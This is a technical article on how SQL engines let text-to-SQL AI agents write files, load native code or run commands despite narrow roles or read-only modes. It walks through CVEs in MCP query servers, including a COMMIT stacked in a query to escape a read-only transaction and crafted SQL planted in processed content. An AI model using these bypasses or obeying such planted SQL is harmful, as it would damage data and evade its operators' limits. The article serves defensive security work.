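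PostgreSQL's developers treat any way for an ordinary role to break through to the operating system as a vulnerability. PostgreSQL (2026) announced fixes for 28 vulnerabilities on August 13, 2026, several of which could lead to code execution without `COPY`. One was in `to_char`, a function that turns dates and numbers into text and that a text-to-SQL agent might use in a monthly sales report. An overlong time-zone abbreviation made the function write past the end of a block of memory, and the developers had received reports of exploits that ran arbitrary code. Another vulnerability let roles with permission to replicate the database make the server load any library available to it. The update limits these roles to an approved list of libraries.

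An agent's narrow role therefore protects the machine only as well as the engine enforces it, so administrators have to install the August fixes, which are in versions 18.6, 17.11, 16.15, 15.19 and 14.24. Support for version 14 ended on November 12, 2026, so servers still running it will not get fixes for newly discovered flaws.

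## How does MySQL write query results to files?

MySQL has no SQL statement that starts a program, but it can write files using `SELECT`, the statement for reading data. Administrators mostly use this to export tables. The tool's role needs the `FILE` privilege to do it, and the server setting `secure_file_priv` can limit these writes to one directory or disable them.

### A SELECT that writes a file

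The manual page for the feature, MySQL's *SELECT ... INTO Statement*, includes an export to CSV (comma-separated values), a text format that spreadsheets can open. In shortened form:

```
SELECT a,b,a+b INTO OUTFILE '/tmp/result.txt'
  FIELDS TERMINATED BY ','
  FROM test_table;
```

MySQL runs the query as usual but writes the rows to the file instead of returning them to the caller. The `FIELDS` line puts a comma between columns. Other options add quotation marks around text or change the line endings.

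Like PostgreSQL's `COPY` to a path, the statement writes the file on the database server's machine, whereas an embedded engine such as DuckDB would write it on the agent's machine. If the sales manager asks for the regional totals as a spreadsheet, an agent could run a statement like this and report success, but the manager wouldn't find the file on their laptop. To export to another machine, MySQL's developers suggest running an ordinary `SELECT` in the command-line client there and saving its output.

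The path cannot name an existing file, so the statement can't alter a password file or a database table. An agent also can't repeat an export under the same name. It may respond to the error by choosing a new name, and after some months the server could hold dozens of copies of sales data that nobody knows about.

A second form, `INTO DUMPFILE`, writes a single row with no separators, line endings or escape characters, so the file contains exactly the bytes in the row. People use it to save data such as stored images, but it could also write a compiled program.

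Neither form needs a table. MariaDB's *SELECT INTO DUMPFILE*, a manual page for an engine derived from MySQL, has this example:

```
SELECT _utf8'Hello world!' INTO DUMPFILE '/tmp/world';
```

The greeting comes from the statement itself, so anyone who can influence the agent's SQL can choose what goes into the file, even if the role can't read any tables.

These are all `SELECT` statements, so a rule that permits only `SELECT` does not block them. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025), a supposedly read-only MySQL tool in Neuron, a PHP framework for building AI agents, allowed `INTO OUTFILE` until version 2.8.12. The word `INTO` does not reliably indicate a file write, because `SELECT ... INTO` can also store a value in a variable.

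### The FILE privilege

A tool connects to MySQL under a role that the manual calls an account. An administrator can limit many of an account's privileges to one database or one table, so that an agent can read sales but not payroll. But `FILE` is an administrative privilege, and MySQL treats administrative privileges as global because they don't belong to any particular database. *MySQL 8 Cookbook* (Appigatla, 2018) states that nobody can restrict `FILE` to one database.

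The `FILE` privilege covers both reading and writing server files, whereas PostgreSQL has a separate role for each. A role with `FILE` can load a server file into a table with `LOAD DATA` or read its contents with `LOAD_FILE()`. Unless `secure_file_priv` prevents it, the role can read any file that the server can read, and MySQL's developers point out that this includes the files in every database directory. An administrator who grants `FILE` so that an agent can export the sales table may therefore also give it access to the file that holds the payroll table.

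MySQL's developers advise against granting `FILE` to anyone who isn't an administrator. A text-to-SQL agent shouldn't need it, because the tool's own code can receive the rows over the connection and save them as CSV. An agent is more likely to have `FILE` because a developer connected it with the administrator's account, which has every privilege, than because someone decided it should write files.

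### Where secure_file_priv allows files

The second control applies to everyone who has `FILE`, and it covers imports as well as exports. MySQL's manual describes three kinds of value:

- A directory name limits the engine to files in that directory. The directory must already exist.
- An empty value sets no limit, so the engine can write wherever the service account has permission.
- `NULL` turns off imports and exports.

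An administrator sets the value before the server starts, and it stays fixed while the server runs. An agent that gets an error therefore can't change the setting from SQL and try again, as a sysadmin can with `xp_cmdshell`. The agent also can't overwrite the configuration file with `INTO OUTFILE`, because the statement can't replace an existing file. Remizov's proposal for PostgreSQL is vulnerable to that kind of overwrite.

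One of MySQL's developers added the option in 2007 while fixing a security problem in the project's own test program. For years the option set no limit by default. The developers narrowed the default in MySQL 5.7. Their design note, *Limit the scope of the FILE privilege in the default installation*, explains that anyone with `FILE` could otherwise create files wherever the server had permission to write. They also made the server log a warning at startup if the value is empty or names the server's own data directory or a directory open to every user. They later brought the new defaults to MySQL 5.6.

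The default now depends on how MySQL was packaged. The common Linux packages, DEB and RPM, use `/var/lib/mysql-files`. Most other builds use a folder called `mysql-files` inside the installation.

The exception is the standalone build, for which the official documents differ. MySQL (2016) changed the default for this build and for Windows builds from empty to `NULL` in version 5.7.16, calling the change "secure-by-default". The manual for version 9.6 lists the standalone default as empty, so an administrator should check the value on the server itself. In MySQL's *Can't distinguish secure_file_priv = NULL and ""* (2015), though, a user reported that a pre-release version of 5.7 displayed `NULL` for both settings, although `NULL` blocks all exports and an empty value allows them anywhere.

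### Why a written file can matter

Many programs treat files in certain directories as instructions. A web server may run scripts from its page folder, a service may read every settings file in a directory when it starts, and MySQL loads native code from a plugin directory. A few lines of text that would be harmless in an export folder could become a web page or a command if written to one of these directories.

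The program that reads the file also acts with its own permissions, which may exceed the database server's, and it may read the file weeks after the agent wrote it. By contrast, a command started through `xp_cmdshell` or `COPY ... PROGRAM` runs under an account that the database administrator can look up and restrict.

Several conditions must hold before this can happen:

- The role has `FILE`, and `secure_file_priv` allows the directory.
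- The service account has permission to create files there.
- Another program picks up new files from that directory, since the statement can't change existing ones.
- That program has permission to read the file and treats its contents as code or settings.

The last condition has become harder to meet. Before version 8.0.17, every user on the machine could change the files that MySQL exported, according to MySQL's manual for version 8.0. Now only the service account can change them, and only that account and its group can read them. A web server running under an unrelated account normally could not open such a file, but one that shares MySQL's account or group still could.

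Administrators control most of these conditions. MySQL's developers warn against running the server as root, because any user with the `FILE` privilege could then create root's start-up files. The server refuses to run as root unless explicitly told to. The developers also recommend making the plugin directory read-only for the server, or limiting exports to a safe directory, so that nobody can use `INTO DUMPFILE` to put executable code in the plugin directory.

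SingleStore's *Setting SECURE_FILE_PRIV*, a manual page for a MySQL-compatible engine, recommends choosing a directory that no other software uses. This is sensible for MySQL too. If a nightly job imports every CSV file in the export directory into the company's accounts, an agent restricted to that directory could still change the accounts by writing a CSV file there, without running a command or having permission to update a table.

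### Two engines that skipped the privilege check

In 2026 the developers of two related engines fixed flaws that let users write files without the required privilege. SingleStore divides MySQL's `FILE` privilege into `FILE READ` and `FILE WRITE`. It told customers that its engine had checked for `FILE WRITE` when a `SELECT ... INTO OUTFILE` statement exported data from a table, but not when the statement had no table in a `FROM` clause. Anyone who could log in to an affected server could therefore create files on it under the service account.

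The flaw mainly affected customers who run SingleStore on their own machines. It did not affect Helios, the company's cloud service, because SingleStore turns on `local_file_system_access_restricted` there, a setting that stops SQL statements from reading or writing the server's files. The setting is off by default elsewhere so that older imports and exports keep working.

SingleStore added the missing check to version 8.9.54 on August 4, 2026 (*Maintenance Release Changelog v8.9*), and to version 9.0.39 a week later (*9.0 Release Notes*). Both documents list the change as an enhancement, so an administrator who reads only the bug fixes could miss it.

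Until the patches were ready, SingleStore told customers to turn on the restriction or, if they needed file access, to set `secure_file_priv` to a dedicated directory. The second measure was weaker than it appeared because the engine compared only the beginning of a path with the setting, an error that version 9.0.49 fixed on December 2, 2026. Before the fix, a limit of `/data/export` would presumably also have allowed `/data/export-old`.

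Administrators who know MySQL could also misread SingleStore's default. SingleStore's *Restricting Local File System Access* gives it as `NULL`, which means no restriction in SingleStore but the opposite in MySQL. The page warns that under this default, a user with `FILE WRITE` can write anywhere the server process can, and even overwrite configuration files. SingleStore may have kept an older meaning, since MySQL's design note for version 5.7 describes `NULL` as the value that let users write anywhere.

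Among other MySQL-compatible engines, OceanBase uses `NULL` in the same way as current MySQL, but MariaDB has no such value. There is a feature request to add it, *support NULL for secure_file_priv parameter*.

| Engine | Default `secure_file_priv` | Meaning of `NULL` |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL | One directory in most packages | No imports or exports |
| OceanBase | `NULL` | No imports or exports |
| MariaDB | Empty, so any directory | Not supported |
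| SingleStore | `NULL` | Any directory |

The other flaw was in MariaDB, which skipped the `FILE` check for both `INTO OUTFILE` and `INTO DUMPFILE` if the `FROM` clause contained only subqueries (queries nested inside the main one), according to NVD's June 2026 entry *CVE-2026-44173*. The developers fixed it in versions 12.3.2, 11.8.7, 11.4.11, 10.11.17 and 10.6.26. In both engines, the check seems to have depended on the statement reading from an actual table, although a statement can write a file without reading from one.

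On an unpatched server, an agent could have written files even if its role was correctly limited to reading one table. By default, `secure_file_priv` would not have limited where those files went in either engine. A similar mistake in MySQL, installed from a common Linux package, would probably have exposed only `/var/lib/mysql-files`. Restricting file access for the whole server is therefore worthwhile even when no role is supposed to have the privilege. In SingleStore, an administrator can change both settings while the server is running, so this restriction also depends on keeping the agent out of the administrator's account.

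## What can SQL do when the engine runs inside the agent's own process?

An embedded engine has no server, roles or service account of its own, so SQL acts with the rights of the program that runs it. If a developer gives the sales manager's assistant a copy of the sales data in an SQLite file, only the tool's code and the assistant's operating-system account limit what the SQL can do. That account usually needs to read the assistant's settings and keys.

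This can still be safer than connecting to a server. If the file contains only regional totals and the assistant runs on a machine with little else on it, a hostile statement can reach little. The risk also depends heavily on the engine. SQLite can load native code from SQL, but only if the application has enabled this. DuckDB, an embedded engine popular for data analysis, reads and writes files from SQL by design.

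### Loading a library of mathematical functions

Developers can add features to SQLite through extensions, which are shared libraries usually written in C. An extension might add SQL functions or a new kind of table. SQLite's manual explains the loading process with a file called `/usr/lib/libmathfunc-4.8.so`, whose name suggests a library of mathematical functions:

1. The application, or a SQL statement, gives the engine the path to the file.
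2. The engine asks the operating system to load the file into the process's memory.
3. The engine looks for the entry point, the function in the library that it should call first. If the caller hasn't named one, the engine tries a standard name and then one based on the file name, here `sqlite3_mathfunc_init`.
4. The engine calls the entry point, which registers the new functions.

An analyst can then call the new functions in a `SELECT`, just like `SUM`. The SQL function that loads the extension, `load_extension`, is also called in a `SELECT`, so it gets past a rule that permits only `SELECT`, as MySQL's `INTO OUTFILE` does.

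The entry point of a mathematics library is ordinary native code. It should only register functions, but the engine can't check what else it does. It runs as soon as the library loads, before anyone calls those functions, and it can read the agent's memory and open the agent's files without starting a shell or a second process. An extension can also stay in memory after the connection closes and register itself with every connection the process opens later, so closing the connection after a suspicious query may not remove it.

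`load_extension` needs a library that the agent's account can already read. This is an obstacle on a machine where only administrators add files, but less of one for an agent that saves email attachments.

### Two switches with similar names

Extension loading is off by default. SQLite's *Enable Or Disable Extension Loading* gives two reasons for the switch: older applications were not prepared for the feature, and developers may want to turn it off while an application runs user-entered SQL.

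An application can load an extension through the C interface, which only its own code can call, or through the SQL function, which any statement can call. SQLite's *Database Connection Configuration Options* describes how the two switches differ:

| What the application has done | C interface | SQL function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default) | Off | Off |
| Turned on `sqlite3_enable_load_extension` | On | On |
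| Turned on only `SQLITE_DBCONFIG_ENABLE_LOAD_EXTENSION` | On | Off |

SQLite's developers recommend the narrower `SQLITE_DBCONFIG_ENABLE_LOAD_EXTENSION`, so that an attacker who injects SQL can't load libraries, and write in *Load An Extension* that use of the broader switch "should be avoided". The same reasoning applies to a text-to-SQL agent. With the narrower switch, the developer's code can load the mathematics library at startup, and the model can use that library's functions but can't load other libraries.

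The narrower switch does not change whether the SQL function is on or off. A developer correcting an older application therefore has to remove the call to the broad switch as well as add a call to the narrower one.

An application can also use SQLite extensions without loading them at runtime. Its developer can link them in when building the program and use a SQLite build option to leave out the loading code. This suits an agent whose developer knows in advance which functions it needs.

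SQLite disables extension loading by default, but its command-line shell enables it at startup. If a query tool passes the model's text to that shell, the model can call `load_extension` without any setup, or use the shell's own `.load` command. As with PostgreSQL's psql, the command-line client gives the model capabilities that the engine alone does not.

### Extension loading in Python

Many agents are Python programs, and Python includes a module for SQLite called `sqlite3`. According to Python's documentation, the module doesn't support extension loading by default, because some platforms, notably macOS, have SQLite libraries without the feature. Whoever builds Python can turn on support with a build option. The same agent may therefore be able to load extensions on a company's server but not on a developer's laptop, because the two have different builds of Python.

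Where the feature exists, Python's `enable_load_extension` method turns on both the C interface and the SQL function. The documentation has this example, shown here without its comments:

```
con.enable_load_extension(True)
con.execute("select load_extension('./fts3.so')")
con.enable_load_extension(False)
```

The second line loads a library for searching text. The library still works after the third line turns loading off, so a developer can run all three lines before the model writes any SQL. If the third line is missing, any later statement on the connection can load a library.

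In the forum discussion *Should we audit enabling loading of sqlite3 extensions (shared libraries)?*, held before the release of Python 3.10, a Python developer proposed moving the method to the narrower switch. The developer later dropped the idea, expecting it to break some people's code "for little benefit". That judgment was reasonable for programs in which people write all the SQL, but it is less convincing for agents.

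Python 3.10 added audit events that let monitoring code record when a program enables extension loading or loads a library through Python's `load_extension` method. Python 3.12 added a `setconfig` method that accepts `SQLITE_DBCONFIG_ENABLE_LOAD_EXTENSION`. With this narrower switch, a new agent can load its libraries through the Python method while leaving the SQL function that loads extensions off.

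### The authorizer

SQLite's closest substitute for a role is the authorizer, a function that the developer writes and the engine calls while compiling a statement. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* explains that the engine calls it for each action the statement would perform. The authorizer can allow the action, reject the whole statement, or ignore the action and let the rest continue. Because the engine has already parsed the statement, the authorizer doesn't have to infer the statement's actions from its text, as a SQL validator outside the engine may have to.

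SQLite's developers suggest using an authorizer to refuse everything except `SELECT` statements when users enter their own SQL. In practice, the rule has to be more detailed. For the manager's question about sales by region, the authorizer must allow the `SELECT`, reads of two columns in the sales table, and a call to `SUM`. A developer who permits `SUM` by allowing all functions also allows `load_extension` if the broad switch is on.

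The same goes for functions the application adds. Python's `create_function` lets SQL call Python code. The documentation's example harmlessly computes a checksum, but if a developer added a function that sends email, any `SELECT` could send one. The application can prevent this by restricting queries to a list of permitted functions.

If the authorizer ignores an attempt to read a column, the engine returns empty values for that column. This can hide salaries from an agent while letting it read names, but the agent may tell a manager that the company has no salary data. Rejecting the statement produces an error, which is easier to interpret.

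The authorizer is off by default. Each connection can have only one, so a software component that installs its own replaces the developer's and could silently remove its restrictions. The engine may also recompile a statement while running it if the database structure has changed, so the application has to keep the authorizer in place until the statement finishes.

### What defensive mode defends

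SQLite also has a setting called defensive mode, which protects the database file from SQL that would deliberately corrupt it. SQLite's list of what the mode disables includes direct changes to the stored table definitions and turning off the journal that the engine uses to undo unfinished changes. The list doesn't mention loading extensions or creating files, though the developers say it is incomplete.

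SQLite's *Defense Against Dark Arts* recommends defensive mode for applications that accept untrusted SQL, along with an authorizer and much lower limits on the size and complexity of statements. It also recommends limits on running time and memory. These last two limits matter more in an embedded engine, because a statement that uses up the memory can crash the agent.

SQLite's developers add that none of these precautions is required to use it safely with hostile input. They regard any crash or memory corruption caused by SQL as a serious bug, and they test heavily for such bugs. But the agent's developer still needs some of the precautions, because the engine is working correctly when a statement opens another file that the agent's account can read.

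An attacker can also prepare a database file with a view, a stored query that looks like a table, that calls one of the application's own functions. An agent that analyzes files from customers could then run that function just by reading the view. SQLite's developers recommend turning off the `trusted_schema` setting, which is on by default for compatibility with older applications, or marking such functions so that only a direct SQL statement can call them.

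### Statements that open and create files

SQLite has no statement for exporting a table as text, but two of its ordinary statements can create database files. One of them, `ATTACH DATABASE`, adds a second database file to the connection, and SQLite's *ATTACH DATABASE* explains that a statement can then use tables from both. An analyst might use it to compare this year's sales with last year's if the company keeps them in separate files. An agent could attach any SQLite database its account can open, which may include the agent's own record of conversations with other users.

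If the named file doesn't exist, `ATTACH` can create it. There are several ways to restrict this:

- The developer can lower the limit on attached databases from 10 to 0, as SQLite's developers suggest for high-security uses. Python's `setlimit` method can do this.
- An authorizer can refuse the statement.
- Two newer switches stop `ATTACH` from creating files or from opening them for writing. rusqlite, a library for using SQLite from the Rust language, dates both to SQLite 3.49.0.

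Both newer switches leave these abilities on by default. With writing off, `ATTACH` can't create files either, but it can open existing ones for reading, so an agent could still read a payroll database. Python's documentation doesn't list either switch as an option for `setconfig`, so Python developers may have to rely on the limit or the authorizer.

The other statement, `VACUUM INTO`, saves a compact copy of the whole database to a new file. People use it for backups. According to SQLite's manual, the file must not already exist unless it is empty, so the statement can't overwrite another program's settings. As with MySQL's `INTO OUTFILE`, the danger depends on where the file goes and who or what reads it. A copy in a shared folder could expose every table. The file name can be any SQL expression that produces text, so a validator that searches for a quoted path may miss it.

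A developer can open an SQLite file read-only, which protects that file from changes. But `VACUUM INTO` creates a new file and leaves the original unchanged. SQLite's developers don't count it as a write operation, so read-only mode can't be relied on to stop it. They also don't describe the two `ATTACH` switches as covering it. Operating-system permissions are more dependable, because neither `VACUUM INTO` nor `ATTACH` can create a file in a folder where the agent's account isn't allowed to.

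### DuckDB reads and writes files by design

DuckDB can query a file without importing it first, which makes it convenient for data-analysis agents. If a user uploads a spreadsheet as `test.csv`, an agent can read it with `FROM read_csv('test.csv');`, since DuckDB lets a query begin with `FROM`. Researchers found vulnerabilities in DB-GPT, a data-analysis agent framework that used DuckDB.

The two engines' defaults are quite different:

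| What SQL can do by default | SQLite library | DuckDB |
|---|---|---|
| Read a CSV or text file | No | Yes |
| Create a file | Yes, as an SQLite database | Yes, including CSV files |
| Fetch a file from the web | No | Yes |
| Load native code from a file | No | Yes, if it has an accepted signature |

DuckDB's developers tell users to treat its SQL "like code in Bash or Python", languages in which a program can normally do anything its user can. They advise against running SQL from an untrusted source without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. They don't present these abilities as a defect, and an analyst working on their own files wants them. But an agent that reads customers' text also has them unless its developer removes them.

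The warning also covers tools that accept less than a full statement. A developer might write most of a query in advance and let the model supply only a filter, such as a condition on the region. Some of DuckDB's programming interfaces accept filters that can contain a complete subquery, so DuckDB's developers advise treating filters with the same caution as SQL. A file path supplied by the model is also risky because it may point to a private file or a web address.

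DuckDB can also store credentials for services such as Amazon's S3 file storage. It hides the keys when a query lists these credentials, but queries can still use the credentials. If a stored credential allows writing to a company's S3 storage, the agent can write there without seeing the key.

### Installing extensions from SQL

DuckDB installs and loads known extensions automatically when a statement needs them. This helps with files in unusual formats, but it also lets a query make the engine download and run native code. DuckDB checks each extension's signature when loading it. By default it accepts both core extensions, which its own team has vetted, and community extensions, which come from other developers.

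The DuckDB team builds and signs the community extensions and requires their source code to be available, but doesn't review what they do, so a signature shows where the file came from, not that it is harmless. The team compares its repository to package collections such as pip and npm, which it says are "essentially enabling remote code execution by design". It recommends turning off community extensions in any web service that runs untrusted SQL.

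Once an application enables extension loading, SQLite accepts any suitable library without checking its signature. DuckDB checks libraries more strictly but enables loading by default. A developer who has used only SQLite could easily miss this difference when switching to DuckDB.

### Locking the configuration

DuckDB's main restriction is a setting called `enable_external_access`. Turning it off stops `ATTACH` from opening database files, stops `COPY` from reading or writing files, and stops functions such as `read_csv` from reading outside sources. The developer can make exceptions for particular files or directories. DuckDB's security page has this example:

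```
SET allowed_directories = ['/tmp'];
SET enable_external_access = false;
FROM read_csv('test.csv');
```

The last line fails because `test.csv` is in the current directory, not in `/tmp`. For an agent, a folder reserved for the manager's uploads would be a better exception than `/tmp`, where other programs often leave files.

A SQL statement generally can't reverse these restrictions, because DuckDB allows most security settings only to be tightened while the database is running. An agent can turn community extensions off, for example, but not back on. Other settings, such as the memory limit, stay changeable until the developer runs `SET lock_configuration = true`, which freezes the whole configuration. This lock is stronger than the option for SQL Server's `xp_cmdshell`, which a sysadmin can turn on again from SQL, but it lasts only until the database restarts. Many data-analysis agents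 can also run Python, and could use it to open a new DuckDB database with the default settings.

DuckDB's command-line client has a simpler option, described in DuckDB's *Safe Mode*. This mode turns off external access, the client's commands for running a shell, and a function that reads environment variables, where developers often keep keys. Once on, it can't be turned off in the same session. An agent that uses DuckDB as a Python library doesn't have this mode, so its developer has to choose the settings individually.

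Willison (2026), in *DuckDB Security Constraints for Untrusted Query Execution*, used Python to test restrictions on untrusted DuckDB queries. Making access read-only, disabling external access and listing allowed paths limited queries to approved data. Locking the settings prevented hostile queries from changing them. Willison also showed how to stop queries that run too long.

An MCP server for DuckDB needs these settings even if it doesn't let the model change data. DuckDB MCP's *Security Guide* covers an extension that turns DuckDB into such a server. The extension's tool for statements such as `INSERT` and `DELETE` is off by default, but a plain `SELECT` in DuckDB can still read files as well as tables.

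DuckDB's developers describe their settings as an extra layer of defense, not a substitute for a sandbox. Willison's results are consistent with this, because a setting can work in every test and still fail if someone finds a bug in the engine. For untrusted SQL, the developers suggest a container, a virtual machine, a version of DuckDB that runs in WebAssembly (a restricted environment originally made for web browsers), or a separate process with minimal privileges. A separate process can run under its own account, much like a database server's service account, so that the engine can read the manager's upload without having the agent's password for the mail service.

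## Why does read-only mode not keep a query tool to reading?

Read-only mode is a setting on a query tool or transaction that is meant to block changes to data. A statement can write a file or start a program without changing any data in the database, so a database engine may allow both in read-only mode. Many tools also try to enforce the mode with their own code, but researchers have found ways to bypass that code in several tools.

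### What PostgreSQL refuses in a read-only transaction

A transaction is a group of statements that the engine treats as a unit. `COMMIT` ends the transaction and keeps its changes, while `ROLLBACK` ends it and undoes them. A client that only needs to look things up can open a transaction with `BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY`. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, the engine then refuses these commands:

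| Command | When the engine refuses it |
|---|---|
| `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE`, `COPY FROM` | Unless the table is temporary |
| `CREATE`, `ALTER`, `DROP` | Always |
| `COMMENT`, `GRANT`, `REVOKE`, `TRUNCATE` | Always |
| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, `EXECUTE` | If they would run one of the commands above |

`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs a statement to measure how long each step takes. `EXECUTE` runs a statement that the client prepared earlier. In both cases the engine checks the inner statement, so read-only mode still blocks a `DELETE` wrapped in `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`.

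PostgreSQL treats `COPY TO` as a read because it leaves the table unchanged, so a read-only transaction allows it even when the rows go to a file on the server or to a program. According to the manual, a read-only transaction can still write to disk in some cases.

The maintainer of LibreDB Studio, a web-based database tool, tested this while building a read-only feature for AI agents. Writing on a Taiwanese developers' forum, libredb (2026), in *讓 AI Agent 唯讀連 PostgreSQL*, reports that a superuser on PostgreSQL 18 could do all of the following inside a read-only transaction:

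- save a query's result to a file on the server
- run a shell command through `COPY ... TO PROGRAM`
- read a server file with a function called `pg_read_file`

Running `ROLLBACK` afterwards undoes the transaction's changes to the database, but it doesn't delete a file the query wrote or reverse the effects of a program it ran.

A read-only transaction restricts changes but does not limit what a statement can read, so the engine also treats reading a server file as read-only. An agent in this mode can still fetch the payroll table if its role has access to it.

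Read-only mode works well within its limits. The engine checks each command as it executes it, so it also blocks an `UPDATE` inside a function that a `SELECT` calls. If the sales manager's assistant has to share a database role with an application that processes orders, a read-only transaction will stop the model from deleting orders by mistake.

Administrators can make read-only the default for a whole database with the `default_transaction_read_only` setting. But a client can override that default for a single transaction with an ordinary SQL statement, without special privileges. An attacker who controls the agent's SQL can therefore do the same, unless something other than the default enforces read-only mode.

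### A transaction that the query could end

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a PostgreSQL MCP server in November 2024 as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to follow. It offered read-only access, and its method was to put a read-only transaction around whatever the model wrote. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how this worked and why it failed. For each call, the server did the following:

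1. It took a database connection from a pool, a set of open connections that it reused.
2. It opened a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the model's string to the engine.
4. It sent `ROLLBACK` and put the connection back in the pool.

With a single statement, this did what the developers intended. When Datadog's researchers sent a command to delete every table, the engine refused it.

The weakness was in step 3, because the server's PostgreSQL library accepted stacked statements, which are several SQL statements separated by semicolons in one string. If the string contained a `COMMIT`, the engine ended the read-only transaction and ran the remaining statements with the role's full privileges. The server's later `ROLLBACK` produced only a warning that there was no transaction to undo. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user asks the agent to run such a string, supposedly to prepare the database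 for a migration, and the engine deletes all the tables.

Datadog classifies this as SQL injection. The classification makes sense even though the tool is meant to run SQL written by someone else, because the server and the model sent their statements over the same connection. PostgreSQL could not distinguish the model's `COMMIT` from one sent by the server.

A narrow role would have prevented the deletion, and Datadog recommends one in any case. But a narrow role doesn't stop one user from disrupting another's queries through a shared connection. Once a string had ended the transaction, it could change settings that stayed in force for the next user of that connection. Datadog gives the example of a time limit of one millisecond per statement, which would make almost every real query fail until the pool discarded the connection. By default, the pool did that only after the connection had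 been idle for 10 seconds, which might take a while to happen on a busy server.

Datadog's patch made two changes to the server:

- It sends the model's text as a prepared statement, a form in which PostgreSQL accepts only one statement at a time.
- It closes the connection after every call, so no settings carry over.

The patch keeps the model inside the read-only transaction but doesn't change what PostgreSQL permits there. A single `COPY` statement that sends rows to a program would still run if the database role allows it.

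### A fix that most users never received

The history of the flaw matters because many people went on installing the server after its developers had given it up.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Anthropic releases the first version, with the flaw |
| November 27, 2024 | A security researcher reports the flaw |
| April 1, 2025 | Datadog, unaware of that report, sends its own with a patch |
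| April 9, 2025 | Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, receives the patch and releases a fix |
| May 29, 2025 | Anthropic fixes the source code and archives the project |
| July 10, 2025 | The server is officially deprecated |
| August 21, 2025 | Datadog publishes its study |

Anthropic never released a package containing the fix, so anyone who installed the server the usual way, through the JavaScript package service npm, still got the flawed version 0.6.2. When Datadog published its study, the npm package had 21,000 downloads a week and a Docker version had another 1,000.

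Automated systems account for many npm downloads, so these figures are not a count of users. They do suggest that deprecation had little effect on people who had already built the server into their systems. Developers also copy reference implementations like this one as a starting point for their own servers, and updating the original package would not have fixed the copies.

### Checking how a statement begins

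A tool can also inspect the SQL before sending it, most simply by checking whether the string begins with `SELECT`. The npm version of mcp-database-server did this, but versions up to 1.1.0 failed to enforce their read-only mode, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that the string could begin with `SELECT` and contain further statements, which the PostgreSQL library would also run.

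ProxySQL, which sits between applications and their MySQL or PostgreSQL servers, checked queries more thoroughly in its `run_sql_readonly` tool. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774*, the validator required an acceptable first word and then searched the whole string for forbidden fragments. ProxySQL then sent the string to MySQL over a connection where it had enabled stacked statements, meaning several statements in one string. The list of forbidden fragments had gaps, so a string could start with a harmless `SELECT` and then rename a table.

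Sawicki, who found the flaw, confirmed that the table had a new name and still held its data. The next query on the tool returned an error, because ProxySQL had put the connection back in its pool without reading all the results. An administrator might well have mistaken this for a network fault. `SET`, `RESET`, `LOCK TABLES` and `KILL` were also missing from the list.

The OSV record lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 as affected, but Sawicki also reproduced the flaw in versions 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 of ProxySQL's AI edition. A company that checks only the OSV record could wrongly conclude that its AI edition is safe.

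Refusing stacked statements would have closed both of these holes, but it would not have fixed the flaw Akamai described in an MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database for fast analytics. The server's validator also checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, and an attacker could read any table with an ordinary `SELECT`. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could call the tool without logging in. StarTree, which develops the server, later added a login option. Akamai says this makes the flaw less severe but does not remove it from the code.

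In PostgreSQL, checking the first word is unreliable even for a single statement. Analysts often begin a query with `WITH`, which names an intermediate result for the rest of the query to use. A tool that supports these queries has to accept `WITH` as a first word, but PostgreSQL also allows a `DELETE` to produce the intermediate result.

### How a SELECT can have effects

A `SELECT` can have effects through the functions it calls. Some functions built into PostgreSQL can end another user's session, change a setting or, for a privileged role, read a file on the server.

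Companies add functions of their own. Suppose the sales department has one called `close_month`, which marks a month's orders as final and returns their total. The manager asks for November's final sales figure, and the model finds the function in the database and writes:

```
SELECT close_month('2026-11');
```

The statement returns a single number, and nothing in its text shows that it changes thousands of orders. The function's definition is in the database, so a validator that examines only the text can't detect the change. In a read-only transaction, the engine would refuse the `UPDATE` inside the function. It would still allow a function written in one of PostgreSQL's untrusted languages to send an email or write a file, because those actions don't change a table.

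Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* describes a server with a filter meant to limit the model to reading. Attackers could get around the filter by calling PostgreSQL functions. This flaw doesn't depend on stacked statements, so fixing the problem that Datadog found may not remove it.

A validator therefore has to check functions as well as commands. PostgreSQL has thousands of built-in functions, and extensions can add more. The validator's developer can either block a list of dangerous functions or allow only a list of safe ones. Allowing only safe functions is more secure because it blocks any function the developer forgot or a later release adds, whereas a list of dangerous functions would let it through. But reports that use a safe function missing from the list will stop working.

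### Lists of forbidden words

AWS used a list of forbidden words in its PostgreSQL MCP server, `awslabs.postgres-mcp-server`. In September 2026, it published two bulletins about flaws in the server's validator.

AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (September 4, 2026) reports that the list was incomplete and that crafted SQL could change data despite the read-only mode. The attacker needed no account and only had to place the SQL in content that the server would process when a legitimate user worked with it. For the sales manager's assistant, that content could be a customer's delivery note.

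HOL's analysis of the patch, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, shows that the list missed PostgreSQL's `set_config` function, which can change a setting from inside a `SELECT`. The validator blocked the `SET` command, which does the same job, by looking for "set" as a separate word, so it didn't match the longer name `set_config`. With a sufficiently privileged role, the function could change a setting that stops triggers from running, and some companies use triggers to record who changed what.

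The corrected version closed several other gaps:

- It blocks a family of functions, all beginning with `dblink`, that let the database server open connections to other machines.
- It recognizes a forbidden function when the name is in double quotation marks. PostgreSQL allows these around any name, but they had hidden the name from the old validator.
- It looks for comments in the original text. Previously the validator tidied up the text first, and this removed a comment marker that it was supposed to find.
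- It blocks `COPY` with a program even when an administrator has allowed the tool to write data.

The quotation marks and the comment marker caused trouble because the validator and the engine parse the same text by different rules, and only the engine's parsing determines what happens. The length of the list has little to do with it.

### Running commands in read-only mode

The gap in the `COPY` check had the most serious result. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published on September 9, reports that a crafted `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` statement could run operating-system commands on the database machine while the MCP server was in its default read-only mode. Three conditions had to hold:

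- The MCP server was older than version 1.1.7.
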